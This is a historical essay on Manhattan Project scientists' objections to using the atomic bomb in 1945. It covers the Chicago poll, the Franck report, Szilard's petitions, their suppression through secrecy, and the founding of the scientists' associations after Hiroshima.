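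Rotblat was judging his colleagues four decades later, and he had not been free to discuss his own decision with them. If he was right, though, few of them were waiting for one another. Those who put off the argument until after the test, or until the war was over, would speak then whether or not their colleagues did. Only the fear for careers clearly weakens as more people speak, because a laboratory can punish one critic more easily than fifty.

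Little of the scientists' concern had reached senior officials by the spring of 1945. On 27 March the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anybody was "flinching from the use" of the bomb. According to Groves's own record, which Byers reproduces, he answered that he had heard no rumors of it. He had an interest in saying so, but he may well have been right. If Hawkins and Simpson remembered correctly, most scientists had not yet begun to discuss the bomb's use.

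### The Chicago poll of July 1945

In July 1945, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the chemist who ran the Met Lab in Chicago under him, to find out what the staff thought about using the bomb. Daniels described his method to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). He took the questions in person to eight section chiefs, on papers marked "Secret", and asked each chief to show them individually to some members of his group. Each voter read five options and put the number of the one closest to his or her view in an envelope. The voting took place in a single afternoon, and Daniels then had every copy of the questions returned and destroyed.

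He received 150 votes. He did not poll the Argonne Laboratory, an outlying part of the project near Chicago, or the Patent Division. About two thirds of the remaining academic staff took part.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
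| 3. Give an "experimental demonstration" in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb in public but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The date in the transcribed memorandum, "Thursday afternoon, July 18", cannot be right, because 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The nearest Thursdays were the 12th and the 19th. A blog by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the first atomic test on 16 July, which points to the 12th. If so, the scientists voted without knowing whether the type of bomb under test would work.

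Options 2 and 3 together received 108 votes, so 72 percent of the voters wanted a demonstration first. Options 1 and 2 together received 92, so 61 percent favored military use. Both totals include the 69 people who chose option 2, and the disagreement is about what they thought a "military demonstration in Japan" was.

Kirstein points out that scientists and officials used "military demonstration" in more than one way. It could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian casualties, but it was also a frequent euphemism for the atomic bombing of military and civilian targets alike. The rest of the sentence does not settle which meaning was intended. The "experimental" demonstration in option 3 was to take place in America before Japanese observers, which suggests that a "military" one in Japan meant an attack. But Japan was to have another chance to surrender before "full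 use", which suggests that the attack was supposed to be limited. Hiroshima could even be read as the military demonstration, and the three days before Nagasaki as the renewed opportunity to surrender, though it is hard to believe that many of the 69 had a destroyed city in mind.

Because of this ambiguity, the share of voters who wanted to show the bomb before attacking anyone with it could be anywhere from 37 to 83 percent. If all 69 imagined a harmless display, such as an explosion over empty country, the total is 124 of the 150 voters. If all 69 imagined an attack on a naval base, it is only the 55 who chose options 3 and 4.

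Two other results do not depend on what option 2 meant. Only 19 people, or 13 percent, chose an option that ruled out military use in the war. The other 87 percent would accept it, at least if Japan had seen a demonstration and still refused to surrender. Only 23 people, or 15 percent, chose option 1, which left the decision entirely to military effectiveness. JF Ptak Science Books puts the number of scientists under Daniels at about 250, which means about 100 did not vote. Even if all of them had chosen option 1, slightly more than half of the 250 would still have chosen something else.

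Compton read the poll as support for using the bomb with some restraint. When Washington asked on 23 July for his own opinion, he replied that he voted with the majority, and that the bomb should be used "but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". This is a fair paraphrase of option 2 if the demonstration was to be an attack, but not if most of the 69 wanted to frighten the Japanese government without killing anybody.

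Despite these faults, the ballot is the best available evidence of private opinion on the project before Hiroshima. It was close to the secret ballot needed to measure what Kuran calls private preferences. The section chiefs knew whom they had asked, and they may have favored some members over others, but members could put a number in an envelope without committing themselves publicly. A petition, by contrast, counts only people willing to sign it.

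The poll is a weaker guide to how worried the scientists were. Daniels's options concerned Japan, and a scientist who feared an arms race could have picked any of them. The Scientific Panel had reported in June that some colleagues favored immediate military use because they thought it would improve international prospects. Teller, who was at Los Alamos and had no vote, had written much the same to Szilard on 2 July. Some of the 23 who voted for option 1 may therefore have been very worried, and some of the 127 others may simply have disliked killing civilians and given little thought to the Soviet Union. No one asked the voters whether they would state their views publicly, or how many colleagues would have to do so first.

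The voters did not see the result unless someone leaked it. Compton and Daniels published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948, after the organized campaign had faded. In July 1945, a chemist who voted for a demonstration in the American desert could not learn from the poll that 38 colleagues had done the same, or that so few wanted to leave the matter to the military. If Daniels had posted the totals on a notice board, the laboratory's opinion would have become common knowledge in an afternoon. Instead, the count went to Compton and the people he reported to, and did not change what everyone else believed about their colleagues' views.

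No one held a similar ballot at Oak Ridge, Hanford or Los Alamos, and the Chicago result is a doubtful guide to opinion there. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that Met Lab scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts. They also had Franck and Szilard among them and had already had a year of anteroom discussions. A vote at Los Alamos in the week of the test might have shown much more support for option 1. It might also have revealed as much unease as at Chicago, among people who had been too busy to mention it. The evidence of hidden worry before Hiroshima is therefore strong for the Met Lab and partial for Oak Ridge. For Los Alamos, it consists of one resignation, one meeting and later recollections.

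## Objections sent through official channels: the Franck report and the Szilard petition

Some of the worried scientists at the Met Lab sent the government their objections through official channels, in the secret Franck report of June 1945 and the Szilard petition to the President in July. Neither document changed the plans for the bomb, and very few people on the project learned how many of their colleagues had objected.

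### The case that Franck's committee made

Within days of Compton's briefing on 2 June, Franck gathered six colleagues to write to the Interim Committee about the politics of atomic energy. They were Szilard, Rabinowitch, Seaborg, the physicists Donald Hughes and Joyce Stearns, and the doctor James Nickson. Rabinowitch drafted the text, and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The group finished what became known as the Franck report on 11 June. It was sixteen pages long and carried a warning under the Espionage Act. The members claimed no authority on national policy. They wrote because they had become "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about.

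The Franck report started from the premise that the secret could not last. British scientists already knew as much of the basic science as the Americans, French physicists could catch up quickly, and Russian physicists had understood the essentials in 1940. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. The United States also could not count on cornering the supply of uranium. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had large deposits of its own.

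The Franck committee did not think having more and better bombs would keep America safe, because a country that expected to lose a long contest would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and exploding them all at once. Without an international agreement, the only protection the members could think of was to break up the big cities and scatter industry until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. They admitted this would be staggeringly difficult.

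That left an agreement. The committee thought that only a lack of trust stood in the way, since every great power, including the Soviet Union, had reason to dread atomic war. How the world first learned of the bomb was therefore of "great, perhaps fateful importance". If America built the bomb in secret and dropped it on Japan without warning, other governments would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish atomic weapons. Americans might object too. The country had large stocks of poison gas that it did not use, and polls showed that the public would disapprove of using it even to win the war sooner.

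The committee proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. America could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and would renounce it if others joined in supervising a ban. The members conceded that this might sound "fantastic".

The Franck report said that the United States could use the bomb against Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. Kirstein argues that officials and historians have repeatedly mistaken this conditional opposition for absolute opposition. The text supports Kirstein's reading, although approval by the United Nations would not have been guaranteed.

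The committee had a different argument for readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, it would start when America first revealed the bomb, so America should delay that moment until it was further ahead. So far, the project had used enormous plants to separate the rare form of uranium or to make an equivalent from it. The next stage was to convert common uranium and thorium into bomb fuel, which the committee expected to yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. If America waited until then, other countries would meanwhile have to decide whether to join the race without knowing that the weapon worked.

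As the committee acknowledged, this argument counts against a display in the desert as much as against an attack on a city. It also fits awkwardly with the claim that secrecy could last only a few years. The members partly recognized this problem, warning that if the public would not support further work without a demonstration, or if enough information leaked for other countries to start work, delay could leave America behind and make other countries more suspicious of it.

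The committee expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The committee had assumed that Russian scientists would retrace the work by themselves, but Soviet spies had passed on secrets from inside the project. The Soviet scientists would presumably have taken longer without this help, so the forecast was partly lucky.

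The committee's predictions about America's own bombs were less accurate. It thought that a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped two months later, yielded about 21,000 tons, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). Most people at Chicago were cut off from the design work at Los Alamos, which may explain the mistake. The mistake affected the committee's argument, because its members doubted that the small, inefficient bombs they expected could break Japan's will when ordinary bombing had already burned most of its major cities.

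The Franck report also outlined how international control might work. In the simplest scheme, agents of an international board would live at the mines and ration uranium ore, leaving each country too little for large-scale separation of bomb material. Countries could still make radioactive materials for science and medicine, but could not generate atomic power. If countries trusted one another more, they could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium mined. This accounting would become harder once reactors could turn thorium into new fuel, so inspectors might have to track thorium as well.

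Under the looser scheme, a country could still build up fuel for its power stations, then break the agreement and make bombs from it. The committee relayed a suggestion to "denature" the fuel by diluting it with other isotopes (forms of the same element) so that it could be used for power but not for weapons. A government that wanted bombs would first have to develop a way to purify the fuel, which the committee expected to take two or three years. Because the members did not trust signatures alone, they wanted any attempt to obstruct the inspectors to count as a renunciation of the agreement.

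### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the Secretary of War was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a note complaining that the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save, and the danger that without its use in this war the world would have no adequate warning of the next one. Still, he urged Stimson to study the report. Stimson may never have read it, but Burr notes that Harrison summarized its main arguments for him on 26 June. By then the Interim Committee had confirmed its advice to use the bomb without warning.

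The Scientific Panel had given its opinion on 16 June in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, signed by Oppenheimer (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It described the views of colleagues who wanted a demonstration but did not mention the Franck report.

Franck's committee wanted a demonstration mainly to make an agreement possible afterwards, and had not promised that a demonstration would end the war. The Panel judged the idea largely by whether it would make Japan surrender. But it also reported that some colleagues expected military use to improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon, and said its own view was closer to theirs. To reduce mistrust, it recommended that, before using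 the bomb, the United States tell Britain, Russia, France and China that the weapon might soon be ready and invite their suggestions for cooperation. The Interim Committee adopted a small part of this when it recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming Allied conference.

The Panel and Franck's committee agreed that trust was important, but disagreed about whether advance notice to allies would preserve it if a surprise attack followed. The Panel did not explain why it would, or discuss the argument that even a country resigned to an arms race should delay the race. The Panel may have had good answers, but Franck's committee never received any.

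### Szilard's two petitions

Szilard had already tried to reach the president. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before the two could meet. Byrnes refused to pass Szilard's memorandum on to Truman. In July, Szilard began collecting signatures for a petition.

Szilard's first version, dated 3 July, appears as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). In it he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared the American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. He asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", but allowed that it might have to reconsider if Japan knew the surrender terms, had assurances of a peaceful life, and still refused to surrender.

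On 4 July Szilard sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He admitted that the petition was unlikely to change anything, but thought it important that many scientists should go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against the bomb on moral grounds. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although Germans who protested had risked their lives and liberty. The scientists could object "without incurring any such risks", and would at worst displease some of the people in charge. He added that their responsibility was greater because the American public did not know there was a choice to make.

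Szilard was too confident about the risks. On the same day, in a letter printed as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, Groves (1945) asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had talked about when the two men met in Washington in 1943. Groves complained that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the letter, points out that if Szilard had given away secrets at that meeting, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had mostly talked about his worries over an arms race.

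Some of Szilard's colleagues objected to his wording, so he rewrote the petition. The text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), omits the phrase "ruthless annihilation" and the comparison with German bombing. Szilard wrote instead that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers possessed the bomb without any controls. He added that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint". He now asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the surrender terms had been "made public in detail" and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

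Accounts differ on how much Szilard's revision changed the petition. Compton told Nichols that Szilard had first asked for no use at all in this war, had failed to get support, and had then rewritten the petition to approve use after a warning. Kirstein replies that both versions were conditional and that the revision mainly softened the tone. Kirstein's reading fits the petitions as a whole, but the 17 July version added an exception to the 3 July version's final request to Truman, allowing use if Japan refused to surrender. This made the petition much easier to sign for someone who thought the bomb might be necessary.

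On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb, and Japan did not accept. This arguably met the petition's milder condition, although it is doubtful that the terms were public "in detail", because Truman and his advisers had left out an earlier draft's promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Some officials thought this was what the Japanese most needed to hear.

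### Who signed, and how many

Accounts of the petition give very different totals, partly because several texts were in circulation at the same time.

| Text | Site | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's petition of 3 July | Chicago | 59, or about 53 by Szilard's later recollection |
| Amended version of 13 July | Oak Ridge | 18 |
| Separate Clinton Laboratories statement | Oak Ridge | 67 |
| Szilard's petition of 17 July | Chicago | 70 |
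| Counterpetition for use without warning | Oak Ridge | 2 |

Nine copies of the final Chicago petition circulated through the laboratory's divisions, and each collected between 2 and 14 names. Szilard told officials in 1945 that he had 67 signatures, and others have counted 68 or 69, but a combined list in the National Archives has 70 names. Two historians gave a figure of 155, which Kirstein finds remarkable. That figure equals the 70 Chicago names plus the 67 and 18 names on two Oak Ridge petitions. An older claim that 88 people signed at Oak Ridge may also come from adding up separate documents, since the two petitions and a counterpetition there have 87 names in total.

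The 18 people who signed the version of 13 July supported Szilard's first petition except for its last paragraph. They wanted Japan to receive "convincing warnings" that a new weapon would be used if it refused to surrender, and America's allies to share responsibility for using the bomb. Franck's committee had also wanted other nations to share responsibility, but according to Kirstein, the 18 had not seen its report.

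Gest signed the longer Oak Ridge list and treats it as a version of Szilard's petition, but its wording and request are different. Its signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb, and to give Japan time to consider, before using it "without restriction". Szilard did not ask for a demonstration in either of his texts. Like the Chicago poll, the two lists show that people who wanted restraint disagreed on what form it should take.

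A signature wasn't a reliable measure of concern either. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and Nickson, signed the petition of 17 July. Franck, Rabinowitch and Seaborg did not, although they had already signed a much longer argument against surprise use. Rank alone did not determine people's thresholds for signing. The signers included Eugene Wigner, one of the laboratory's most eminent physicists, and an assistant director, Walter Bartky. At least twenty others were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles, and two were soldiers assigned to technical work.

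The signers had different reasons. When Szilard handed the petition over, he told Compton that some of them favored using the bomb early, because a long delay might look like concealment and make other nations distrustful. Others wanted to put off even a demonstration until the government had decided how to deal with the arms race.

Wigner carried a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where people signed readily until the Army stopped it from circulating. One reason the Army gave was that the text implied the project had a usable bomb, or would soon have one. The petition does not seem to have circulated at all at Los Alamos.

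Edward Teller was supposed to circulate the petition at Los Alamos. The museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes him, from a much later interview, as saying that Oppenheimer talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics and knew too little about it. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in. Some writers claim that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found no sign of a formal ruling.

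*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), a letter from the time, gives a different impression and does not mention Oppenheimer's advice. Teller told Szilard that he was not really convinced by his objections and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He wrote that if Szilard did convince him, he would stop working on the bomb, but he doubted he would start protesting.

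Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, so he had a reason not to mention him in it. Teller may also have later remembered himself as more reluctant than he was. Oppenheimer probably did discourage him, but the letter suggests that he needed little discouragement. Either way, the effect on everyone else at Los Alamos was the same. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, though she assumed the military had long since decided to use the bomb.

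### From Chicago to a secret file

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him, against his inclination, to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton six unsigned copies and put the signatures in a sealed envelope. To protect the signers, he asked that nobody open it except the person authorized to open the President's mail.

Compton sent the papers to Nichols on 24 July. Nichols forwarded them to Groves the next day and recommended that they go on to the President. He added that, taken together, they "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". He based this on the Chicago poll, counting everyone who had voted for a "military demonstration" as a supporter. Groves kept the papers for about a week, then sent them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima.

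The papers got no further, and in May 1946 Gordon Arneson, an Army officer who had been the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote a memorandum explaining why. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to give their views through the Scientific Panel. He saw no useful purpose in sending the papers to the White House, particularly as the President was abroad. Accounts differ on whether Stimson was back from the Potsdam conference on 1 August, but either way his assistant Harrison put the papers in the secret file, and Truman never saw the petition.

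Arneson's second reason is strange because it treated the Panel's opinion as proof that the scientists had been heard. The Interim Committee had confirmed its advice, with the Panel's support, nearly four weeks before Szilard finished collecting signatures, and the petition existed because many scientists disagreed with that advice.

A direct approach could sometimes get an objection to the president. Knebel and Bailey, in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 magazine article based on newly released files, reported that a letter from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, apparently reached Truman. The letter, which said "This thing must not be permitted to exist on earth," made no visible difference. Gest, too, thinks the project had too much momentum by then for a petition to stop it, and Szilard said in 1960 that he had never thought his petition likely to change events.

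Szilard later made fun of his decision to send the petition through official channels. In his story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Russian occupiers try him for his part in the bomb, and he offers the petition in his defense. The prosecutor has it struck out because Szilard should have known better than to give it to the head of his project to forward through Groves's organization.

### Secrecy after Hiroshima

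The scientists' objections to the bomb remained unknown to the public after the bomb itself became public knowledge on 6 August. Szilard's petition contained nothing about how to build a bomb, and he told the Manhattan District that he meant to declassify it himself and publish it. An officer telephoned to say that Groves wanted it reclassified as secret. Szilard insisted on a written explanation and soon received a three-page letter stamped "Secret". The officer who wrote it said he could not know what was in Groves's mind, but supposed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed the work.

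The petition stayed secret for more than a decade. Gest dates its declassification to September 1958, while other accounts date it to 1961. The stamps on Szilard's covering letter may explain the difference, since they refer to a Defense Department directive of 27 September 1958 and carry a handwritten date of 3 November 1961.

The Franck report came out sooner, but in censored form. Rabinowitch asked the Army to release it in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that some of the cuts had a plausible technical purpose. The censors removed mentions of thorium, which Groves was trying to buy up around the world. They also changed the committee's description of the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a "thousand" times, probably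 because "million" hinted at the hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts were purely political. The censors deleted the sentence about the "fateful importance" of how America revealed the bomb, a warning that surprise use could destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing appeal to treat the decision as long-range policy. The committee had written that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone", and the censors changed the phrase to "considerations, merely, of military tactics". They blotted out one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. In it the committee feared that early, unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent". Readers in 1946 could see that some scientists had objected to a surprise attack, but the censors had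 weakened the scientists' most important reason for objecting.

Officials also kept track of the petition's signers. Two lists, which Dannen dates from internal evidence to late 1945 and late 1946, sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many of them left the project. Dannen concludes that the lists were meant for retaliation. Kirstein, who examined them too, regards them as intrusive monitoring but found no evidence of a purge. According to the museum's account, most of the signers did not continue in weapons work, some because they could not get a clearance and others because they did not want to. That doesn't show that anyone used the lists against them. The lists were drawn up after the war, so they can't have frightened anyone out of signing in July, but they suggest that people who worried about putting their names on paper had reason to.

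### What the scientists could learn from one another

Within a division at Chicago, the petition probably made people more aware of one another's views, because they argued about the wording and anyone who signed a sheet could see the names already on it. But no sheet had more than 14 names, and Szilard put the signatures in a sealed envelope. This secrecy helped protect research assistants who worried about losing their jobs. It also prevented undecided scientists from seeing a list of 70 colleagues and concluding that signing had become ordinary.

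Scientists knew even less about dissent at other sites. Gest found no evidence that Szilard ever learned how many people at Oak Ridge had taken his side. The 18 who wanted allies to share responsibility for the bomb did not know that a committee in Chicago had recommended much the same thing a month earlier. Compton, Nichols, Groves and the officials in Stimson's office knew the most about the dissent, since between them they had the report and all the petitions. None of them wanted to tell the laboratories how much dissent there was.

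The secrecy rules kept the objections from becoming common knowledge, and those who objected received no response they could show to a hesitant colleague. Rabinowitch later recalled feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", because one could write or even travel to Washington and never get a reaction. The signatures did not change the number of scientists speaking in public, which remained zero, so a scientist who would speak only after five or ten others had done so had no more reason to speak in late July than in May.

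In 1989, when the National Archives put a page of the Szilard petition on display, Gest went to ask for a copy of the sheet with his own name on it and began to find out how many others had signed.

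## From August to December 1945: the scientists organize in the open

On 6 August 1945 President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. The project's scientists could now say what they had been working on, but they did not know how much more they could say. The government partly settled this on 12 August by publishing the Smyth report, which the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written for Groves. Smyth explained nuclear fission, the reactors that made plutonium and the methods of separating uranium, but said little about how the bomb worked. In his preface he wrote that citizens bore the final responsibility for national policy, and that the report was meant for scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to them. In the foreword Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

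A physicist who addressed a civic club that autumn could therefore use any technical fact in the Smyth report but could not safely go beyond it. It was less clear whether scientists could also publish political opinions, and they spent the next two months finding out. Szilard wrote in December that the War Department had asked scientists to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) attributes the request to Groves and says it probably reached the laboratories through leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton.

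Those leaders were still using official channels. On 17 August the Scientific Panel sent Stimson its views on future weapons and national security, in a *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel's members had disagreed over the wording, as Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight* show. In his draft, Oppenheimer doubted that even much better atomic weapons would help to end war. Lawrence wanted to tell Stimson that the country had to stockpile atomic weapons for as long as it needed strong armed forces, and could probably stay ahead for years. The four men left stockpiles and supremacy out of the final letter.

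The first open complaint came from Chicago at the beginning of September, in a speech by Samuel Allison, a physicist who had read the countdown at the first atomic test. *Use of Atomic Force* (1945), a summary of an American press story in New Zealand's Evening Post, describes him as spokesman for 17 scientists who were horrified by how the government had used their discovery. Allison said he had hoped dropping a bomb on an empty island or in Japanese waters would be enough.

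Allison's threat, however, was about secrecy. He said that scientists had been virtually locked up since the project started and would not work on anything they could not freely publish. If strict censorship continued, he said, they would take up "an elaborate study of the colours of butterflies". Allison spoke out less than four weeks after Hiroshima, though Drueding is broadly right that the scientists' groups stayed publicly quiet for two months after the bombings.

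### The statement that Washington kept

Scientists at Los Alamos founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 30 August, two weeks after Japan announced its surrender. Its founders believed that their special knowledge gave them political responsibilities beyond those of other citizens. They finished a public statement by 7 September, and almost all the laboratory's civilian scientists signed it (Thorpe 2006, *Oppenheimer*). In it, they described the bomb's power and argued that an international organization had to control the weapon.

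Victor Weisskopf, a theoretical physicist, sent the statement to Oppenheimer and asked him to get the Interim Committee's approval for its release. Oppenheimer passed it on, but the War Department blocked it. Weisskopf then asked whether the association could write a purely political statement and send it directly to newspapers, radio commentators and members of Congress. Oppenheimer replied that he could not argue against letters from individuals but strongly opposed any group statement, which he thought would be "a breach of faith with the administration". He said that if the members released one, he would give up his work in Washington and return to California. He also told them that the War Department had classified their first statement as a state paper.

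William Higinbotham, the physicist who chaired the association, was pleased at first because he thought the statement had started a helpful discussion in the cabinet. But the members soon realized that they had lost control of the statement. Much the same thing had happened to Szilard in August, when the Army reclassified his petition as he was preparing to publish it.

Groves then disparaged the scientists' authority to speak on policy at an IBM lunch in New York, and the *New York Times* printed his speech on 22 September. John Manley, a physicist trying to stop his colleagues at Los Alamos from embarrassing the administration, wrote to Groves on 26 September that the speech had made this considerably harder. Two days later Groves apologized to Norris Bradbury, the acting director, for the trouble.

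The staff wanted to send the Interim Committee a protest. Oppenheimer told Bradbury that he had no objection, but that the committee was "largely defunct" and would probably not give the answer they wanted. The staff, who had sent the committee their statement three weeks earlier, had not known this. Oppenheimer added that public discussion was very desirable but should wait until after the President's message to Congress on atomic energy, which he expected soon. At a meeting of the association, Higinbotham urged the members to accept this. They agreed to publish nothing until the President had spoken, and voted without dissent to tell Oppenheimer that they were "strongly behind him".

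The association stayed silent in September because its members were waiting for permission and trusted the man who had told them to wait. Thresholds do not explain the silence, since nearly everyone had already signed and each scientist had good reason to think that most colleagues agreed.

Robert Wilson, who had called the wartime meeting about "the gadget", lost patience, wrote his own version of the statement and mailed it to the *New York Times* as an individual. Wilson later called this "a serious violation of security", but said it made the front page and nobody ever questioned his right to send it.

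Thorpe gives no date for Wilson's letter. On 14 October the New York Times ran *400 Experts Decry Lone Atom Policy* (1945) on its front page, reporting that Los Alamos scientists thought efforts to keep the bomb secret would be disastrous and demanded control by a world authority. The report may have been based on Wilson's letter, or on a statement the association itself released after Truman sent his message on 3 October. The headline's mention of 400 experts fits a group statement better. Either way, the Los Alamos scientists' views took about five weeks to get into print.

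### Chicago, Oak Ridge and New York

Scientists at Chicago had been discussing the postwar world since 1944, but they set up a formal association almost four weeks later than those at Los Alamos. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*, scientific employees of the Met Lab founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on 26 September. Its first chairman was John Simpson, one of the young physicists who had gathered in the anteroom during the war. Past and present scientific employees from any part of the Manhattan Project could join if they had worked on some aspect of the bomb.

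The members adopted a constitution on 30 October. They undertook to work out what scientists thought about the problems of nuclear energy and what their responsibilities were, and to educate the public. In December they began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Franck, Szilard and Seaborg joined, as did Farrington Daniels, who had conducted the July poll. Daniels ran the Chicago laboratory, so its junior chemists could see that joining would not offend him.

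Oak Ridge had at least two groups, the Association of Oak Ridge Scientists at Clinton Laboratories and the Atomic Engineers of Oak Ridge. The American Institute of Physics' *Association of Oak Ridge Engineers and Scientists and related groups records* show that they later merged. Some of the Clinton scientists signed their petition against Groves's claims on 24 September, two days after the *New York Times* printed his speech, so the petition was probably a reply. If so, Groves provoked scientists at two sites in the same week, and neither group had to hear from the other.

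In New York, project scientists at Columbia University formed another association. A further group, the Association of Manhattan District Scientists, issued a preliminary statement that an archive page of the same name dates to August 1945. That date would make the group the earliest of all, but it is almost certainly wrong, because the page also describes the statement as a response to the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department did not make public until October.

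In a later account of its origins, the Federation of American Scientists says local groups "sprung up spontaneously" at universities and research facilities. Neither Thorpe nor Drueding suggests that the Chicago founders were imitating Los Alamos. The timing is also compatible with the Federation's account. Scientists at several sites had heard the same news in August and resented the same restrictions, and they began to organize within about seven weeks of Hiroshima. Contact between the sites became much more important in October.

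### From separate groups to a federation

During the war Groves had controlled travel between sites, but by October scientists were carrying news from one laboratory to another. On 7 October Oppenheimer brought the May-Johnson bill to Los Alamos and persuaded the association's executive committee to endorse it unanimously. Around 9 October Szilard brought copies to Chicago, and the association there met that evening. Many there read the bill as a plan for military control.

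Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had moved from the Met Lab to Los Alamos, was visiting Chicago at the time. On 11 October he wrote angrily to Higinbotham that the scientists' representatives in Washington had asked them not to comment, to avoid delaying the bill. His confidence in Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi was "shaken". Drueding quotes him as believing that "these worthy men were duped" and had never had a chance to see the bill.

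Anderson's letter is good evidence that scientists at one site influenced those at another. The Los Alamos committee had heard only Oppenheimer's case for the bill. Four days later its chairman, Higinbotham, learned from Anderson, a colleague he trusted, that Chicago scientists had read the same text and were alarmed. Anderson also told him why they objected, which makes it hard to distinguish a cascade from persuasion in this case.

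By Monday 15 October several scientists were working from an informal headquarters at the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. Two days later Howard Curtis, from the Clinton Laboratories association, testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Oppenheimer and openly disagreed with him. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations "to force a showdown". By 31 October people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to form a national organization. The Federation of Atomic Scientists dates its founding to November.

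The Federation began as a young people's organization. Drueding, drawing on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, reports that only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November were 35 or older.

The movement was already spreading beyond the project. On 31 October, 515 scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appealed for "international cooperation of an unprecedented kind". Most of them probably had not done war research on the atomic bomb, although the Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) says they had. MIT's largest wartime laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory, developed radar. One of its division heads, Ivan Getting, wrote in a supplement to the appeal that the chance of an adequate defense against atomic missiles was practically zero.

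In another supplement, Louis Ridenour, a physicist and missile expert, argued that the greatest danger was a bomb planted in peacetime. He wrote that an enemy could hide one in a grand piano, and that the spying needed to prevent this would make everyday life "all but intolerable". Franck's committee had also warned of bombs hidden in American cities, but its report was still secret. Ridenour may have heard the idea from someone on the project, though any physicist who knew the rough size of the weapon could have thought of it.

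Scientists at the two universities formed the Association of Cambridge Scientists late in 1945 and affiliated it with the Federation. Scientists in Pasadena, California, did the same. These newer groups seem to have copied existing ones. Most of the papers in the American Institute of Physics' *Association of Cambridge Scientists records* are newsletters, press releases and statements from sister organizations. The Los Alamos association's weekly newsletter had reached its eleventh issue by January 1946. That issue contained the Federation's new constitution, but according to a note on the one surviving copy, the association never distributed the issue and destroyed the other copies.

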